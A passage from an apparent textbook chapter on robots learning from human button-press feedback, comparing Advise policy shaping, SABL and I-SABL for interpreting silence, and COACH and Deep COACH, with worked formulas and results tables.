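Action biasing and control sharing let a person's signal influence the choice of action, but a designer still has to decide how much each press should count. Knox and Stone found good weights by trying many. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues proposed in *Policy Shaping* that the robot calculate the weight from how often the teacher is right. Their method, Advise, treats a press as a "right" or "wrong" label on the action the robot has just taken, and calculates how probable those labels would be if the action were the right one.

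### From labels to a probability

Advise needs to know one thing about the teacher, the *feedback consistency*, C. This is the probability that a label matches the truth about the action. Suppose Sophie has picked up the eggs several times in the same state, and the person has said "right" r times and "wrong" w times. If picking up the eggs is the right action, each "right" has probability C and each "wrong" has probability 1 − C, so this set of labels has probability

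Cʳ (1 − C)ʷ.

If it is the wrong action, the two probabilities change places:

(1 − C)ʳ Cʷ.

Before any labels arrive, Advise treats the two possibilities as equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability that the action is right is the first expression divided by the sum of both. Cancelling the factors they share leaves

P(right) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D),

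where D = r − w, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones.

With C = 0.8, the probability that the action is right is 0.80 after one "right" label, 0.94 after two, and 0.20 after one "wrong" label. Each extra "right" multiplies the odds by C / (1 − C), which is 4 for this teacher. For a teacher with C = 0.55, it is only 1.22, so the robot would need about 14 more "right" labels than "wrong" ones to be as sure as it is after two "right" labels from the first teacher. At C = 0.5, the labels carry no information. Below 0.5, they are useful again because the robot can believe the opposite of each label.

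This formula judges each action separately, so several actions in a state can all be right. In their tests, Griffith and colleagues used a stricter version, which assumes that the person has one best action in mind for each state. A "right" for one action then also counts against the others. The resulting *feedback policy* is

π_F(a) ∝ C^D(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of D for all other actions),

where ∝ means that the robot rescales the results to add up to 1. At the start of Sophie's Kitchen, the robot has seven possible actions. If C is 0.8 and the person says "right" after it picks up the bowl, the one-best-action version gives that action a probability of 40%. The separate formula gives it a score of 0.8 and the other six 0.5 each, which comes to only 21% after rescaling.

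### Combining the labels with experience

The robot also learns from the task's own rewards. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over each action's value instead of a single estimate. The robot draws a value for every action many times and counts how often each comes out highest. This gives a learned policy, π_R, whose numbers are the robot's probabilities that each action is best. Advise multiplies the two policies and rescales:

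π ∝ π_R × π_F.

Suppose the robot's experience gives picking up the eggs a probability of 0.3 and turning to the table 0.7, and the person says "right" once for the eggs. With C = 0.8, the products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the probability of picking up the eggs rises to 0.24 / 0.38, or 0.63, and the robot now prefers that action. With C = 0.55, the products are 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165 and 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.315, so the probability rises only to 0.165 / 0.48, or 0.34, and the robot still prefers turning to the table.

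The person's influence also fades as the robot gains experience, without a preset schedule. If experience has led the robot to give the eggs a probability of only 0.01 of being the right choice, one "right" from the more reliable teacher raises it to about 0.04.

This works only if the robot is as confident as it should be. Bayesian Q-learning, the learning algorithm used with Advise, tends to become certain too soon, so Griffith and colleagues added an exploration setting and tuned it by hand for each game. Advise itself needs no hand-tuned weight for the human signal.

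The labels never enter the reward, so the robot can't increase its reward by going round in circles to collect them. In the three-cell corridor, a "right" for stepping to the middle affects only the choice at the start. Once the robot is in the middle, a "right" for stepping to the goal makes stepping back less likely. But the robot learns nothing from a label about any other state. Some of Knox and Stone's maze robots found a detour after learning from human reward, which they couldn't have learned to do from Advise's labels alone.

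Future-directed rewards remain a problem because Griffith and colleagues assumed that every label refers to the last action and left credit assignment for later work. If a person praises the empty bowl just after Sophie puts down the flour, Advise quadruples the odds that putting down the flour was right. Lowering C doesn't properly fix this, because C describes random slips, whereas a person who uses the button to steer will make the same "mistake" every time.

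### Tests with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, the player had to eat two food pellets on a five-by-five grid without being caught by a ghost. In Frogger, the player had to cross a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. In both games, a win added 500 points, a loss subtracted 500 and each step subtracted 1.

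The teacher was a program that compared the player's actions with the best action in each state, which someone had marked by hand. It commented on a set share of the actions and got a set share of those comments wrong. In the ideal case, it commented on every action and was always right. In the moderate case, it commented on half the actions and was right 80% of the time.

The scores below cover the first 300 games. A score of zero means the learner did as well as the same learner without a teacher, and a negative score means it did worse.

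| Method | Pac-Man, ideal | Frogger, ideal | Pac-Man, moderate | Frogger, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Advise clearly performed best in the ideal case. With moderate feedback, it performed best on Frogger, but on Pac-Man it did worse than action biasing and slightly worse than reward shaping.

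The paper reports two further conditions, one with rare feedback and one with unreliable feedback, but the headings in its results table don't match the settings printed beneath them, so it is unclear which figures belong to which condition. Either way, Advise scored best in six of the eight tests, and its worst score was −0.01. Control sharing did worse than having no teacher in three of the tests.

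Several experimental choices favoured Advise. The researchers gave it the teacher's true consistency, while the other methods kept the settings that had worked best in the ideal case. Where a state had several equally good actions, the researchers also took 10 points off all but one of them. This made the games fit an assumption that only Advise uses, that each state has a single best action.

In a footnote, Griffith and colleagues call the results for reward shaping misleading because the learner could get stuck in infinite loops when feedback was rare or unreliable. In Frogger this happened whenever a label was worth more than 1 point, so they had to use 1. In Pac-Man the player moved back and forth between neighbouring cells until the ghost came close enough to drive it away. As with the virtual dogs, a bias towards praise can't explain the loops, because the simulated teacher had no such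 bias.

The best argument for Advise comes from a larger version of Frogger, with four cars and 33,360 states. The researchers kept all the settings from the small game. Advise still helped, while the other three methods did about as well as learning without a teacher. The weights in those three methods shrink on a schedule that a designer has to match to the length of the task. Advise's parameter C stays the same when the task grows because it describes the teacher.

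A wrong value of C can do harm. When the true value was 0.8, setting C to 0.55 in Advise wasted most of the feedback. Setting it to 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but the researchers warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. With C at 1.0, the robot treats its teacher as always right, so it will abandon the right action after one mistaken "wrong" and won't reconsider it until every alternative in that state has also earned a "wrong".

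### The referees' objections

NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published the referees' reports and the researchers' replies. One referee objected that Advise does turn labels into values, because D is a number. The researchers replied that D only determines how likely the robot is to take an action and is never combined with its estimates of reward. Bahrpeyma makes a similar distinction, describing TAMER as a replacement for the reward and policy shaping as guidance that acts on the policy.

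A little algebra shows that the referee had a point. The one-best-action feedback policy is proportional to (C / (1 − C))^D(a). Suppose the robot's learned policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), a common rule in which τ (tau) sets how random the choice is. Multiplying the two policies gives

π(a) ∝ exp( [Q(a) + τ ln(C / (1 − C)) × D(a)] / τ ).

The expression in square brackets is the sum that action biasing uses, with D as the human signal and τ ln(C / (1 − C)) as its weight. At C = 0.8, each additional "right" adds 1.39τ to the action's score. With this kind of learner, Advise is a form of action biasing that calculates the weight instead of having the designer set it. The researchers come close to saying this in their reply to another referee, where they call action biasing the most similar method and describe removing the tuned settings as their main advance.

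A different referee thought it too strong to assume that people know only one good action per state, since a teacher might waver between two. The researchers had assumed that a person would pick one action far more often than the others. They replied that if a teacher wavered, both actions would still become more likely than the bad ones, only more slowly, and that the separate formula could be used in such cases.

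The same referee worried about trainers who change their standards on purpose. For example, a trainer teaching a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for going near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. The researchers answered that early feedback would still lead the robot to explore the right area, and that its own experience of the task's rewards would take over once the feedback stopped.

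That reply works only if the task has rewards of its own. Otherwise, the old labels count indefinitely. If the trainer said "right" ten times when the robot waited beside the chain, the trainer would have to say "right" more than ten times for touching the chain in that state before the robot preferred it. Saying "wrong" when the robot waits would speed this up, but trainers who use this technique just stop rewarding the earlier step, and Advise doesn't treat the absence of a label as feedback.

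### Twenty-six human teachers

In 2015, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested the method with real people in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. Twenty-six volunteers watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each action to give them time to respond, so it was mostly clear which action a press referred to. The researchers gave each person's labels to a Q-learning program, which used them throughout 1,000 games. The researchers chose the separate formula, which allows several actions to be right, and assumed C = 0.7 for everyone.

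They compared the volunteers with a program that had learned one winning policy and labelled the same videos. The scores are average points per game over the 1,000 games.

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
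| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People's labels improved the score twice as much as the program's on the first board and more than three times as much on the second, although the researchers had expected the program to be the better teacher. The program labelled any action that differed from its own policy as bad, even if the action was part of another way to win, while people approved of several good strategies. The referee was therefore right to question the idea of a single best action, but the result doesn't show that people would teach better than a program that recognised every good move.

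The paper's margins of error are based on repeated runs of the learning program, so they understate how much teachers differ. But even if all the variation came from differences between the 26 people, the margins would be about 6 and 22 points, smaller than the 18 and 41 points by which people beat the simulated teacher.

We still don't know from this study whether labels work better as evidence than as reward, because Cederborg and colleagues never gave the same labels to a learner that treated them as reward. Their results do show that ordinary people's labels are good enough for policy shaping. They didn't test the formula's main assumption about errors, which is that each label is independent evidence, and they note that a person who misjudges an action once will probably misjudge it again. A child who wrongly thinks a French noun is masculine will approve the same wrong answer every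 time, and each press will raise the robot's estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

### When the teacher says nothing

The volunteers stayed silent after an average of 30% of the actions. After the first round, Cederborg and colleagues told half of them that silence would count as a sign that Pac-Man had made no mistake, and the other half that it would count as a sign that Pac-Man could have done better. Everyone then judged mirror images of the same videos.

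Telling people that silence meant "good" removed most of the benefit of their teaching on the second board. These people were told to press "correct" only when they were sure that Pac-Man had made the best move, so the learner missed much of their approval if it ignored silence in this comparison, as it seems to have done. The other group was told to press "correct" for any reasonably good action, and their labels stayed about as useful as before. With 13 people in each group, the gaps of 12 and 39 points between the groups could still be due to chance.

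The researchers also reused the labels from the first round, changing only how the learner interpreted silence. Counting it as "good" improved the scores. Even for people who had been told that silence meant "bad", counting it as "good" worked better than counting it as "bad".

This result has a simpler explanation than silence signaling approval: the researchers had played the games in the videos themselves, so most of the moves were decent. The program learned better when they replaced all the labels with "good" than when they replaced them all with "bad". Counting silence as approval therefore partly means copying the researchers' play. A robot that has just started learning makes mostly bad moves, so the same rule could teach it to repeat them.

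In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) instead let the meaning of silence depend on the teacher. Their model uses three probabilities: ε (epsilon) that the teacher misjudges an action, μ⁺ that they say nothing after an action they consider right, and μ⁻ that they say nothing after one they consider wrong.

If a teacher mostly praises right actions and ignores wrong ones, with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the probability of silence is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14 after a right action and 0.86 after a wrong one. Silence from this teacher is therefore evidence of about six to one that the action was wrong. If the two μ values are swapped, so that the teacher mostly punishes, silence is equally strong evidence that the action was right. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence is not evidence either way, as Advise assumes.

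If a robot in the corridor knew that its teacher praised correct steps and ignored wrong ones, it would treat silence after a step back as evidence that the step was wrong.

Such teachers are common, at least in some groups. Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers, including dog trainers, to teach a virtual dog to chase rats out of a field. In 125 of 227 training sessions, the person usually praised right actions and said nothing after wrong ones. In 93 sessions they usually responded to both, and in only six they mainly punished. But paid online workers who taught the same dog usually responded to both in 151 of 178 sessions and relied mainly on praise in 25, so a robot can't safely assume that everyone teaches the same way.

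### A live comparison with numerical rewards

The dog study also compared ways of interpreting the presses. Rats appeared at 12 points around the field, and the dog had to learn which of four directions to run in for each point. One learner, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), used the model above with μ⁺ and μ⁻ set equal, so it ignored silence. Its rule is then the same as the one-best-action version of Advise, with C = 1 − ε and no task reward. Two other learners counted each press as +1 or −1 and chose the action with the highest average. One ignored silence, like TAMER, and the other counted it as zero, like Cobot.

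With SABL, the dog learned the right direction for all 12 points in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the learners that used averages. Unlike Cederborg and colleagues' experiment, this one used human teachers to compare the two interpretations, and its results favour treating the presses as evidence.

The advantage can't have come from avoiding reward cycles, because the dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared. Part of it may have come from how mistaken labels affect averages. Suppose the right action has received nine "right" labels and one accidental "wrong". It averages 0.8, while a bad action with a single accidental "right" averages 1.0, so a learner that uses averages prefers the bad one. Counting labels as evidence gives the right action a D of 8 and the bad one a D of 1.

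SABL also used only the last press after each action, which let people correct a slip, while the other two learners added up all the presses. We can't tell how much of the gap this explains. Slips were common enough to matter, since 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit labels were wrong, as were 3.4% of those from online workers who taught a dog or a robot.

A second group of volunteers, many more of them experienced dog trainers, tested SABL against I-SABL, a version that works out the teacher's habits as it learns. Once explicit labels have made the right action clear for some of the rats, I-SABL checks how often the person stayed silent after right and wrong actions, and uses that pattern to interpret silence elsewhere. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, and SABL in 23%.

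Wrongly assuming what a teacher's silence means is much worse than ignoring silence. In a test with a simulated teacher that mostly praised, on a larger grid where each move affected the next, I-SABL needed about 69 steps to identify the task, and a learner that ignored silence needed 153. A learner that assumed the teacher mostly punished failed in most runs, because it treated every mistake that drew no feedback as a correct action.

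Teachers' habits can also change. In about 7% of sessions in the first volunteer study, the teacher switched halfway through from mainly praise to a balance of praise and punishment. The model cannot represent this change, or a satisfied teacher like Cobot's User M, whose feedback declined over time.

### Learning how reliable the teacher is

Advise also needs a value for C, which is unknown for a new teacher. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) estimate it by comparing the labels with what the robot has learned for itself. If the robot is 90% sure that an action is best, and the person has called it "right" eight times and "wrong" twice, the estimate of C for that action is (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2) / 10 = 0.74. The robot repeats the calculation as its beliefs change and averages the results over the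 situations it meets.

In a Pac-Man test with eight simulated teachers, whose true consistency (C) ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the program's estimates of C settled on the right values. The program learned faster than it did when it assumed a C of 0.8 for every teacher. A teacher with C = 0.2 was as useful as one with C = 0.8, because the program learned to reverse the meaning of that teacher's feedback.

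The method works only if the task has its own reward. If a household robot's owner is the only person who can define the task, the robot has nothing to check the labels against. An owner who labels actions correctly 80% of the time would produce the same labels as an owner who has the opposite preferences and labels actions incorrectly 80% of the time.

Advise typically needs a lot of feedback before it makes a noticeable difference. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) therefore add a step in which, after each attempt, the program asks for labels only on the actions it is least sure about. It learned faster in most of their tests, which included a simulated task of controlling blood glucose. The teachers were programs, as they were in the first tests of Advise 12 years earlier.

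### States that never repeat

Counting labels for each state works on a small grid, but a robot arm almost never returns to exactly the same position. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replaced the counts with a neural network that predicts the probability that each action is right. Their method, Deep Policy Shaping, multiplies these predictions by the policy of a deep Q-network.

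The training takes the teacher's reliability into account. If the network gives an action a probability y of being right, it expects a "wrong" label with probability

y(1 − C) + (1 − y)C.

The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the expected probability of the person's label. Suppose the network is 90% sure that an action is right and the person says "wrong". With C = 1, the expected probability of that label is 0.10 and the penalty is 2.30. With C = 0.75, the probability is 0.30 and the penalty is 1.20, so a disagreement with a less reliable teacher changes the network less.

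Wei and colleagues tested this on the simulated arm they had used to examine DQN-TAMER, the neural-network version of action biasing. Another trained network supplied about 1,000 labels, and they gave Deep Policy Shaping the true value of C. They averaged the results over 100 randomly chosen settings. When all the labels were correct, Deep Policy Shaping earned 16% more reward than learning without feedback and 11% more than DQN-TAMER, both statistically significant differences. When 75% were correct, it earned about 4% more than learning without feedback, and when 60% were correct, about 2% less. Neither of those differences was significant.

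Deep Policy Shaping's clearest gain over DQN-TAMER came with perfect labels. Allowing for label errors can't explain that gain, because there were none. With 60% correct labels, the main benefit of Deep Policy Shaping was that it avoided the significant harm seen with DQN-TAMER.

Deep Policy Shaping also limits how far the network's predictions can stray from 0.5, and tightens the limit over time, because the network can still learn too much from bad labels. A designer has to choose how quickly to tighten it, as with the shrinking weight in action biasing, although Advise was meant to remove this kind of choice.

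## Does the right interpretation change as the robot improves?

Q-learning, TAMER and Advise interpret a button press differently, but all three assume that its meaning stays the same throughout training. If picking up the eggs is the right action, it should get the same feedback on the robot's fiftieth attempt as on its first. MacGlashan and colleagues argued instead that people judge an action against what the robot usually does, so their feedback is neither a fixed reward nor a fixed label. A mediocre action gets praise if the robot has been doing badly and a complaint if it has been doing well.

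### The same step after good and bad behaviour

To test this, the researchers asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without walking on green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight across the green tiles. An "alright" dog avoided them by a roundabout route that began with a step to the left, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The researchers showed people examples of all three and told them that earlier training had already made their dog bad, alright or good.

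Each person then watched the dog make three trips and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at zero. The dog followed a script. Its behavior was bad, alright or good on the first two trips, depending on the group, but on the third trip every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of that trip.

| Behaviour on the first two trips | Mean rating | Median rating |
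|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those after alright behaviour and those after good behaviour (p < 0.01 for both, corrected for multiple comparisons). The alright and good groups didn't differ significantly from each other. Ratings in all three groups also differed significantly from zero, although the positive result after bad behaviour depends on a one-sided test and would narrowly miss the 5% threshold in a two-sided test.

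Earlier studies had found that people give less feedback as training goes on, as Cobot's User M did, but tiredness or boredom could also explain that. Fatigue can't explain why, after watching the same number of trips, people in one group praised a step that people in another group punished. They may simply have compared the step with the last few they had seen. For a robot, this has much the same effect as comparing the step with its policy, because people judge that policy mainly from its recent actions.

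### Why advantage fits, and where it doesn't

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles an action's advantage, which is its action value minus what the robot's current policy would achieve on average. Suppose a state has three actions, with action values of 0, 5 and 10, and the robot already behaves well everywhere else. While the robot almost always picks the worst action, its average is about 0, so the middle action has an advantage of about +5. Once it almost always picks the best action, its average is about 10, so the middle action has an advantage of about −5. The middle action's value is still 5, but choosing it is now worse than following the robot's current policy.

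The table shows what happens in between, for a robot that chooses only the best or the worst action until it tries the middle one.

| How often the robot picks the best action | Average value | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| 25% | 2.5 | +2.5 | +7.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| 75% | 7.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| 100% | 10 | −5 | 0 |

The last column shows why a teacher praises a good action less as the robot takes it more consistently. Once the robot always picks the best action, it cannot improve, so the teacher can only stay silent or criticize.

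Professional animal trainers learn to give feedback that changes with the animal's policy. They gradually reduce praise for habits, give more praise for bigger improvements, and reward a halfway step only until the animal has mastered it. For example, a trainer might first reward a rat for approaching a chain and later only for pulling it.

The dog experiment doesn't fit the model perfectly, though. If a dog always takes the alright route, taking it again has zero advantage, so people should have left the slider in the middle. Instead, they gave the lowest average rating of the three groups. People may expect a learner to improve from one trip to the next, and so judge each step against what the dog should be doing by now, which is a higher standard than what it has been doing.

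The reward cycles that Ho and colleagues found are also hard to explain with advantage. If every action has a predictable result, its advantage is

A(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the task's own reward. Leaving out the discount, the V terms cancel around any loop, as Ng and colleagues' potentials do, so the total feedback should equal the task reward collected on the way. A lap through the garden that never reaches the house earns no task reward, so it should not earn a positive total. Yet most people still gave it one after the dog had behaved perfectly for two days. People do seem to praise habits less, as the lower ratings after seven perfect days suggest, but more slowly than the advantage model predicts.

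### How COACH learns from the feedback

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In a standard actor-critic method, the "actor" is the policy and the "critic" is a learned estimate of how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the person. After each action, it changes the numbers θ (theta) that determine the policy:

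θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(s, a).

Here f is the person's feedback, α is the learning rate, and the last term is the direction of change that makes the chosen action more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. If the person gives no feedback, f is zero and the policy doesn't change.

Suppose the robot at the shelf has a preference score for picking up the eggs and another for turning to the table, and the learning rate is 0.3. If the scores are equal, a "+1" for the eggs raises the probability of picking them up from 50% to 57%. If the robot already picks them up 90% of the time, the same press raises the probability only to 90.5%.

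Praise for a habit therefore adds little, which helps when a teacher's standards rise. In the rat example, Advise needed more than ten new labels to outweigh ten old ones. COACH needs about five for touching the chain to overtake waiting beside it, assuming these are the only two options and start out equal.

People react late, so COACH applies each press to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. It can also spread credit further back with an *eligibility trace*, a running total of the directions from recent actions:

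e ← λe + ∇ log π(s, a), and then θ ← θ + α × f × e.

If λ (lambda) is 0, only one action receives credit. If λ is 0.9, an action ten steps earlier receives about 35% as much credit, so a person can respond to a whole sequence without pressing the button after every step.

### What the person has to supply

The researchers proved that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the average feedback for each action equals the action value minus an amount that may depend on the state but not on the action. The advantage and the action value both meet this condition. Without a trace, either one still meets it when the person adds a constant amount of encouragement, because praise that is the same for every action in a state cancels out on average. With a trace, the extra praise also counts towards earlier actions, so the robot again has an incentive to keep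 receiving it.

To give exact advantages, a teacher would have to know how likely the robot was to choose each action. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a real teacher can only estimate this by watching. The teacher would also have to give feedback in the right proportions, which is impossible with a button that sends only +1 or −1. Getting the sign right would still be enough for small updates to improve the policy on average, at least if the robot keeps separate scores for every state. But the dog experiments suggest that people often get the sign wrong too, so real feedback doesn't meet the condition behind the proof.

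In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang (2020) showed some people live how possible feedback would change a Q-learner's internal state, which helped only weakly. People taught best when the learner had a low discount factor and a high learning rate. Such a learner's estimate for each action mostly reflects the latest judgement of it, which suits a teacher whose judgements change, although the experiment didn't test for advantage.

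Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can settle on a worse policy if the person sends the task's own rewards as feedback, because it ignores the discount factor. For example, suppose going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 and then nothing. Going right is better at any discount factor below 0.6, but COACH still goes left. Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies each piece of feedback by the discount factor once for every step since the attempt began. They proved that E-COACH converges when the feedback is consistent and takes the form of task rewards, advantages, or labels of 1 for a correct action and 0 for an incorrect one.

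The proof for labels adds up feedback over an endless run, so it doesn't cover a task that stops at the goal. In the three-cell corridor, those labels are the same rewards that could make looping worth more than finishing. E-COACH maximises the discounted total of the feedback, so looping could score higher there too. That wouldn't happen with true advantages, because the advantages of the robot's later actions average out to zero.

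### Matching the algorithm to the feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared three algorithms on a simulated grid where the learner had to reach a goal without entering certain cells. A program supplied the feedback, and each combination ran 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own reward | learned | sometimes failed | did poorly without a trace, but learned with one |
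| +1 for each right action | did poorly because of reward cycles | did best | did well |
| Advantage | mostly did poorly, and 14% of runs still failed after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | did best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, and COACH handled the other kinds best. TAMER was tested in a simplified version that added up the feedback for each action instead of learning to predict it. Q-learning had trouble with advantage feedback here, but it learned from all three kinds of feedback in a grid test by Shah and colleagues. The simulated advantages were also exact, unlike human feedback.

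### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

The main test on a physical robot used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. It chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds, using hand-designed image features to pick out a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. The teacher could send +1, −1 or +4 with a Nintendo Wii controller.

With COACH, the robot learned to follow the ball, keep a certain distance from it, and hide from it by backing off and turning away. It also learned to drive to the cylinder, and to go back and forth between the cylinder and the ball. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including checking that it worked.

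The teacher built up the last two behaviours in stages. To teach the robot to drive to the cylinder, the teacher first trained it to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then sent a +4. Afterwards the robot could find the cylinder without the ball. The +4 button had its own trace, with λ set to 0.9999, so an action's share of the credit halved about every 3.8 minutes. For the other two buttons λ was 0.95, and credit halved about every 0.45 seconds.

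TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two built up in stages. One of those failures is little evidence about the advantage interpretation, because TAMER's short credit window meant a single reward at the end couldn't reinforce the whole drive to the cylinder. The results are also qualitative. The only teacher was one of the researchers, who deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved, which is the teaching style COACH is designed for. The study shows that a skilled teacher can train a real robot quickly with COACH, but not that other people would find it easier to use than TAMER.

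### When praise undoes a lesson

The other failure, on the back-and-forth task, came from forgetting, and MacGlashan and colleagues built a scenario to show how this happens. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They first taught TAMER to stay still with many rapid rewards, which the program added up into one large reward. Then they taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once, it drove forward.

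TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying still, so a small one lowered the prediction. Suppose it predicts 5 for staying still and 4 for moving forward. With a learning rate of 0.3, a reward of 1 changes the first prediction to 5 + 0.3 × (1 − 5) = 3.8, and moving forward now has the higher prediction. If people praise the robot less strongly as it improves, the weaker praise can make it abandon what it has learned. Giving no reward would have been safer, because TAMER ignores silence.

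COACH avoids this problem because any positive feedback makes the action more likely. Advise also avoids it, because it counts each "right" as further evidence that the action is correct. The example therefore counts against treating a press as an exact rating to predict, but interpreting the press as advantage isn't the only alternative.

### COACH with a neural network

The TurtleBot depended on hand-designed image features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduced Deep COACH, which replaced those features with a neural network, and tested it in the video game Minecraft. They first trained part of the network to compress images, using 10,000 pictures from random play. Two of the researchers then taught the agent to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes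 and fewer than 100 presses.

Original COACH, given the same compressed images, sometimes got stuck repeating one action regardless of feedback. This happened because it makes only small updates to strong habits, so punishing an action the robot takes 99% of the time changes its policy very little. Deep COACH counters this by keeping the probabilities of different actions close together, so a few presses can change which action is most likely.

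Deep COACH also stores past feedback and reuses it, which is a problem if feedback depends on the policy. In the example with values of 0, 5 and 10, early praise for the middle action is out of date once the robot has learned the best one. Deep COACH adjusts for how much more or less likely the robot now is to take the stored action, but this adjustment can't turn old praise into criticism. Arumugam and colleagues saw brief lapses late in training, which they traced to updates from stored experience. Deep COACH usually recovered, but Deep TAMER sometimes permanently lost what it had learned.

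The teachers gave less feedback as Deep COACH improved, and the researchers took this as a sign that the feedback depended on the policy. But most of the feedback was negative, so it would have declined anyway as mistakes became rarer. Sophie's teachers mostly gave praise, so feedback from Deep COACH's expert teachers may be a poor guide to what ordinary people do.

### What newer studies add

The GUIDE recordings provide evidence from a larger group, whose ratings were inconsistent. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration at first and later expect the program to head for the goal, which would fit interpreting the ratings as advantage.

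Careless rating would produce the same pattern. The five-second comparisons should remove the effect of a slow change in standards, and they did improve learning in all three tasks for the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests. But across all 50 people, the comparisons did slightly worse on the treasure hunt than predicting the ratings directly, so changing standards can't be the whole problem. The recordings should allow a more direct test of whether people rated the same behaviour lower when the program was performing better.

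Other recent work tests algorithms more than people. *Digi-Q* (2025), which studies programs that operate digital devices, compares computed advantages with human judgements of whether an action makes progress. In its examples, a better learning method produces advantages that agree more closely with those judgements. But the paper assumes that good actions should have positive advantages, and doesn't vary how well the program usually behaves.

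*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that people often gave different ratings to runs with similar programmed reward. It also cites a review of preference-learning methods published between 2012 and 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the methods on anyone but themselves. Nobody seems to have fitted reward, action value and advantage to the same people's feedback while varying the robot's skill. The 2017 dog experiment is the closest test so far.

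### Reward, guidance or something else

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes TAMER as treating feedback roughly as the action value under the policy the person has in mind, and COACH as treating it as the advantage under the robot's own policy. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review of reward shaping distinguishes the two more sharply. It classes COACH, unlike TAMER, as "reward-adjacent" guidance and lists an advantage signal as "Not a reward". The review leaves open whether treating such signals as rewards contributes to instability in other learning methods.

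In that review, "guidance" broadly means any method that leaves the reward unchanged and changes something else. A person using COACH still judges what the robot has done and can't point to the bowl to show it what to do next. Praise for the empty bowl would make the robot more likely to put the flour down. The person is giving human reward, which COACH uses to change the choice of action.

COACH's calculation isn't always distinctive, either. On the TurtleBot, the researchers used a variant that changes the preference scores directly, by the same amount however strong the habit already is. With separate scores for every state and no trace, this variant is the same as the one-best-action version of Advise without a task reward, with α in place of ln(C / (1 − C)). The TurtleBot variant also loses the advantage COACH had over Advise in the rat example.

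With a long trace, COACH instead reinforces earlier actions according to all the feedback that follows, as an ordinary reward-maximising method would. The TurtleBot's controller used both short and long traces. The +1 button mostly reinforced what the robot had done in the last second or so, while the +4 button worked much like a reward for reaching a goal.

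## Is it better to score an action or to say what to do instead?

A person who scores actions has to wait for the robot to act and then judge what it did, whether the algorithm treats the score as a reward, a label or an advantage. A teacher can give an instruction such as "go left" before the robot acts, but instructing is harder for the teacher than scoring. Whether it is worth the extra difficulty depends partly on how much more information the robot gets from an instruction than from a score.

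### How much one message can convey

Suppose a robot at a crossroads can go left, right, forward or back. Only one choice is correct, and the robot doesn't know which. If it goes back and the person says "wrong", three possibilities remain, whereas "go left" would leave only one.

Information theory measures this difference in bits. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so "go left", which picks out one of four actions, conveys 2 bits. "Correct" also conveys 2 bits, but a robot that chooses at random hears it only a quarter of the time. "Wrong" conveys just 0.42 bits, so a label conveys about 0.81 bits on average.

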